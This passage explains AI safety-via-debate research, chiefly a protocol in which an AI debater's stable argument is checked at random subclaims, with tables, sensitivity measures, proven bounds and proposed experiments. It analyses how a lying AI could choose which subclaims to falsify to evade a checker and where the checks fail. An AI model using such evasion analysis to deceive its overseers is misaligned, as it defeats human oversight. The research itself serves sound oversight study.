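*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol. In its example, an AI system has written a social science paper whose statistical method depends on an assumption. Everyone agrees beforehand that the assumption is justified if most of the correct published papers support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that two thirds of them, 66, support the assumption. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers really support it, so she must have misreported at least 17. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, just over a quarter, of finding one she misreported.

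If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper would change the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice immediately loses. The table shows how quickly the problem shrinks as the claimed majority grows.

| Papers that Alice counts as supporters | Fewest misreported if the claim is false | Chance that one check finds a misreported paper | Sensitivity | Random checks for a 95% chance |
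|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 | 149 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 | 26 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 11 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 | 7 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 5 |

The fourth column is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of computation. It can be explained using a liar who randomly chooses which subclaims to get wrong, always choosing enough to overturn the conclusion. The liar wants each subclaim to be wrong as rarely as possible. The fractional block sensitivity is one divided by the lowest probability the liar can achieve for the subclaim most often wrong. With 66 supporters, the liar has to get 17 of them wrong, so that probability is 17/66 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. For an argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps, the sensitivity is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when this number is at most ρ.

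Bob can use the same calculation to decide how often to check each subclaim. Suppose the argument about the papers also needs the premise that no papers exist beyond these 99. Adding an essential premise raises the sensitivity by one, from 3.9 to 4.9. Bob should check that premise about 20% of the time and a random supporter the rest of the time. A stable argument can therefore include essential premises, but only a few.

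In the full protocol, Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. These answers must give her overall answer under a rule that everyone accepted in advance. Bob rejects the argument if its sensitivity is above the limit, and otherwise picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After the last round, a person judges whether Alice's answer to the remaining subclaim is right. Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the other player does, an honest Alice with a stable argument always wins and Bob has at least a fixed chance of catching a lie on every question. Both results are stronger than the average guarantee of prover-estimator debate and apply to the same class of problems.

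### Three rounds of debate

A lie has to survive each round to be caught, so the chance of catching it falls as the debate gets deeper. Over d rounds with a sensitivity of ρ in each, Bob catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim about a paper depended on 99 further claims, and each of those on another 99, the argument would have 99³ = 970,299 final subclaims. With a sensitivity of 4 in each of the three rounds, Bob would still have at least a 1 in 64 chance (4³ = 64) of catching a lie in a single debate. Running 191 debates would give him a 95% chance. Stability helps less in very deep arguments, since ten rounds with the same sensitivity reduce his chance to about one in a million.

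Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better in this setting. To be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, Bob and the judge together have to examine at least

> (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

final subclaims, if every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final subclaims are all different. For a sensitivity of 4, three rounds and a 5% error rate, that is at least 58. For the 1,000-step argument divided by ten three times, it is 900. The judge alone might examine only one step, but then Bob has to do nearly all the searching.

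The bound assumes that Bob and the judge can tell whether a step is right only by examining it. A pharmacist faced with Argument B goes straight to the premise about rifampicin. If experts can often guess where a mistake is likely to be, they could do much better than the bound. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use what Bob knows.

### What the people involved have to know

The theorem requires people to verify that the subclaims settle the claim, which takes background knowledge. Suppose that 66 of 99 papers report a higher INR in patients who take warfarin with an antibiotic. Alice points out that rifampicin is an antibiotic and concludes that the patient needs less warfarin. Her argument has a sensitivity of 3.9, and each of the 66 papers says what she claims, so Bob could check them all and find nothing wrong. Her mistake is in the rule she uses to get from the papers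 to the patient. A pharmacist would reject that rule because rifampicin is an exception, but a layperson who accepted it at the start would go on to accept Argument B.

Even a sensible rule can fail for a reason that is hard to see. If 60 of the 66 papers used the same patient records, a majority of papers is much weaker evidence than it looks. Someone has to notice the shared records before agreeing that a majority is enough.

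The theorem also assumes that the human judges the final subclaim correctly. In Li and colleagues' example, that subclaim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. A layperson can often read what a paper concludes, but judging whether it is correct may take years of training. Repeating the debate won't correct a mistake that all the judges share, which is why UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires good human input as well as a solution to obfuscated arguments. A stable argument makes it easier to find a subclaim that the judge would recognise as false, but it doesn't help with a false subclaim that the judge would accept.

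Random mistakes by the judge also prevent the developers from treating a single loss as proof of a lie. If a judge gets 1% of final subclaims wrong, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 191 debates about 85% of the time. The developers could instead compare how often she loses, but in this example an honest Alice would lose 1% of debates and a liar might lose only about 2.5%, so telling them apart would take many more debates.

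### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect to find stable arguments in empirical science and law, where people reach conclusions by combining many uncertain pieces of evidence. They expect mathematical proofs to be unstable, because one bad step can ruin a proof. But Lean can check those steps, so they suggest using it for mathematical subclaims and debate for the rest.

Many practical arguments fit neither description. An engineer may argue that a plant is safe because each of ten hazards is under control, but one uncontrolled hazard would make that conclusion false. A single fact about the patient can change the advice about warfarin. Li and colleagues think people should be very suspicious of a sensitive argument that relies on imprecise human judgements, which is reasonable advice for a judge. But if the judge rejected every sensitive argument, the engineer would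 have no way to show that such a plant is safe.

Sometimes an author can find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a programmer who adds many tests to code, so that a reviewer who doubts any one test may still reasonably accept that the code works. Similarly, an author could support the warfarin advice with enzyme studies, dosing records and clinical trials, each of which bears on the whole conclusion.

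Repeating the same question is less useful. Taking the majority answer of several people, as Chen and colleagues suggest, protects against random mistakes but not against a liar who can choose which answers to falsify. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 questions and five people answer each one. The liar has to change three answers out of 5,000, which is a smaller share than one out of 1,000.

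The theorems don't establish how common stable arguments are. Researchers could find out by collecting, say, 200 past decisions in medicine, law and engineering for which the right answer is now known. Experts would write the best argument for each right answer, and other experts would mark which combinations of errors would overturn it. If most of these arguments had a sensitivity below 5 and needed only two or three rounds, debate could check them with little work. If the sensitivity was usually close to the number of subclaims, the new protocols would reject most honest arguments in these fields. The researchers should also record how often the second group disputed the rule for combining the subclaims, since a stable argument can still be wrong if that rule is bad.

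A separate experiment could measure how well experts find a false step. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Researchers could use the team's method to build false arguments of 100 steps, check every step to locate the mistakes, and keep the arguments with exactly one mistake. They would mix these with honest arguments of the same length. An expert who knew the right answer would choose ten steps to examine in each argument. In a false argument, random choices would include the false step 10% of the time. If experts did little better than that, the obfuscated arguments problem would be as serious in practice as it is in theory. If they found the false step in most of the false arguments and rarely objected to a true step, they would be relying on knowledge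 that the theorems leave out, and debate might work for arguments that are far from stable.
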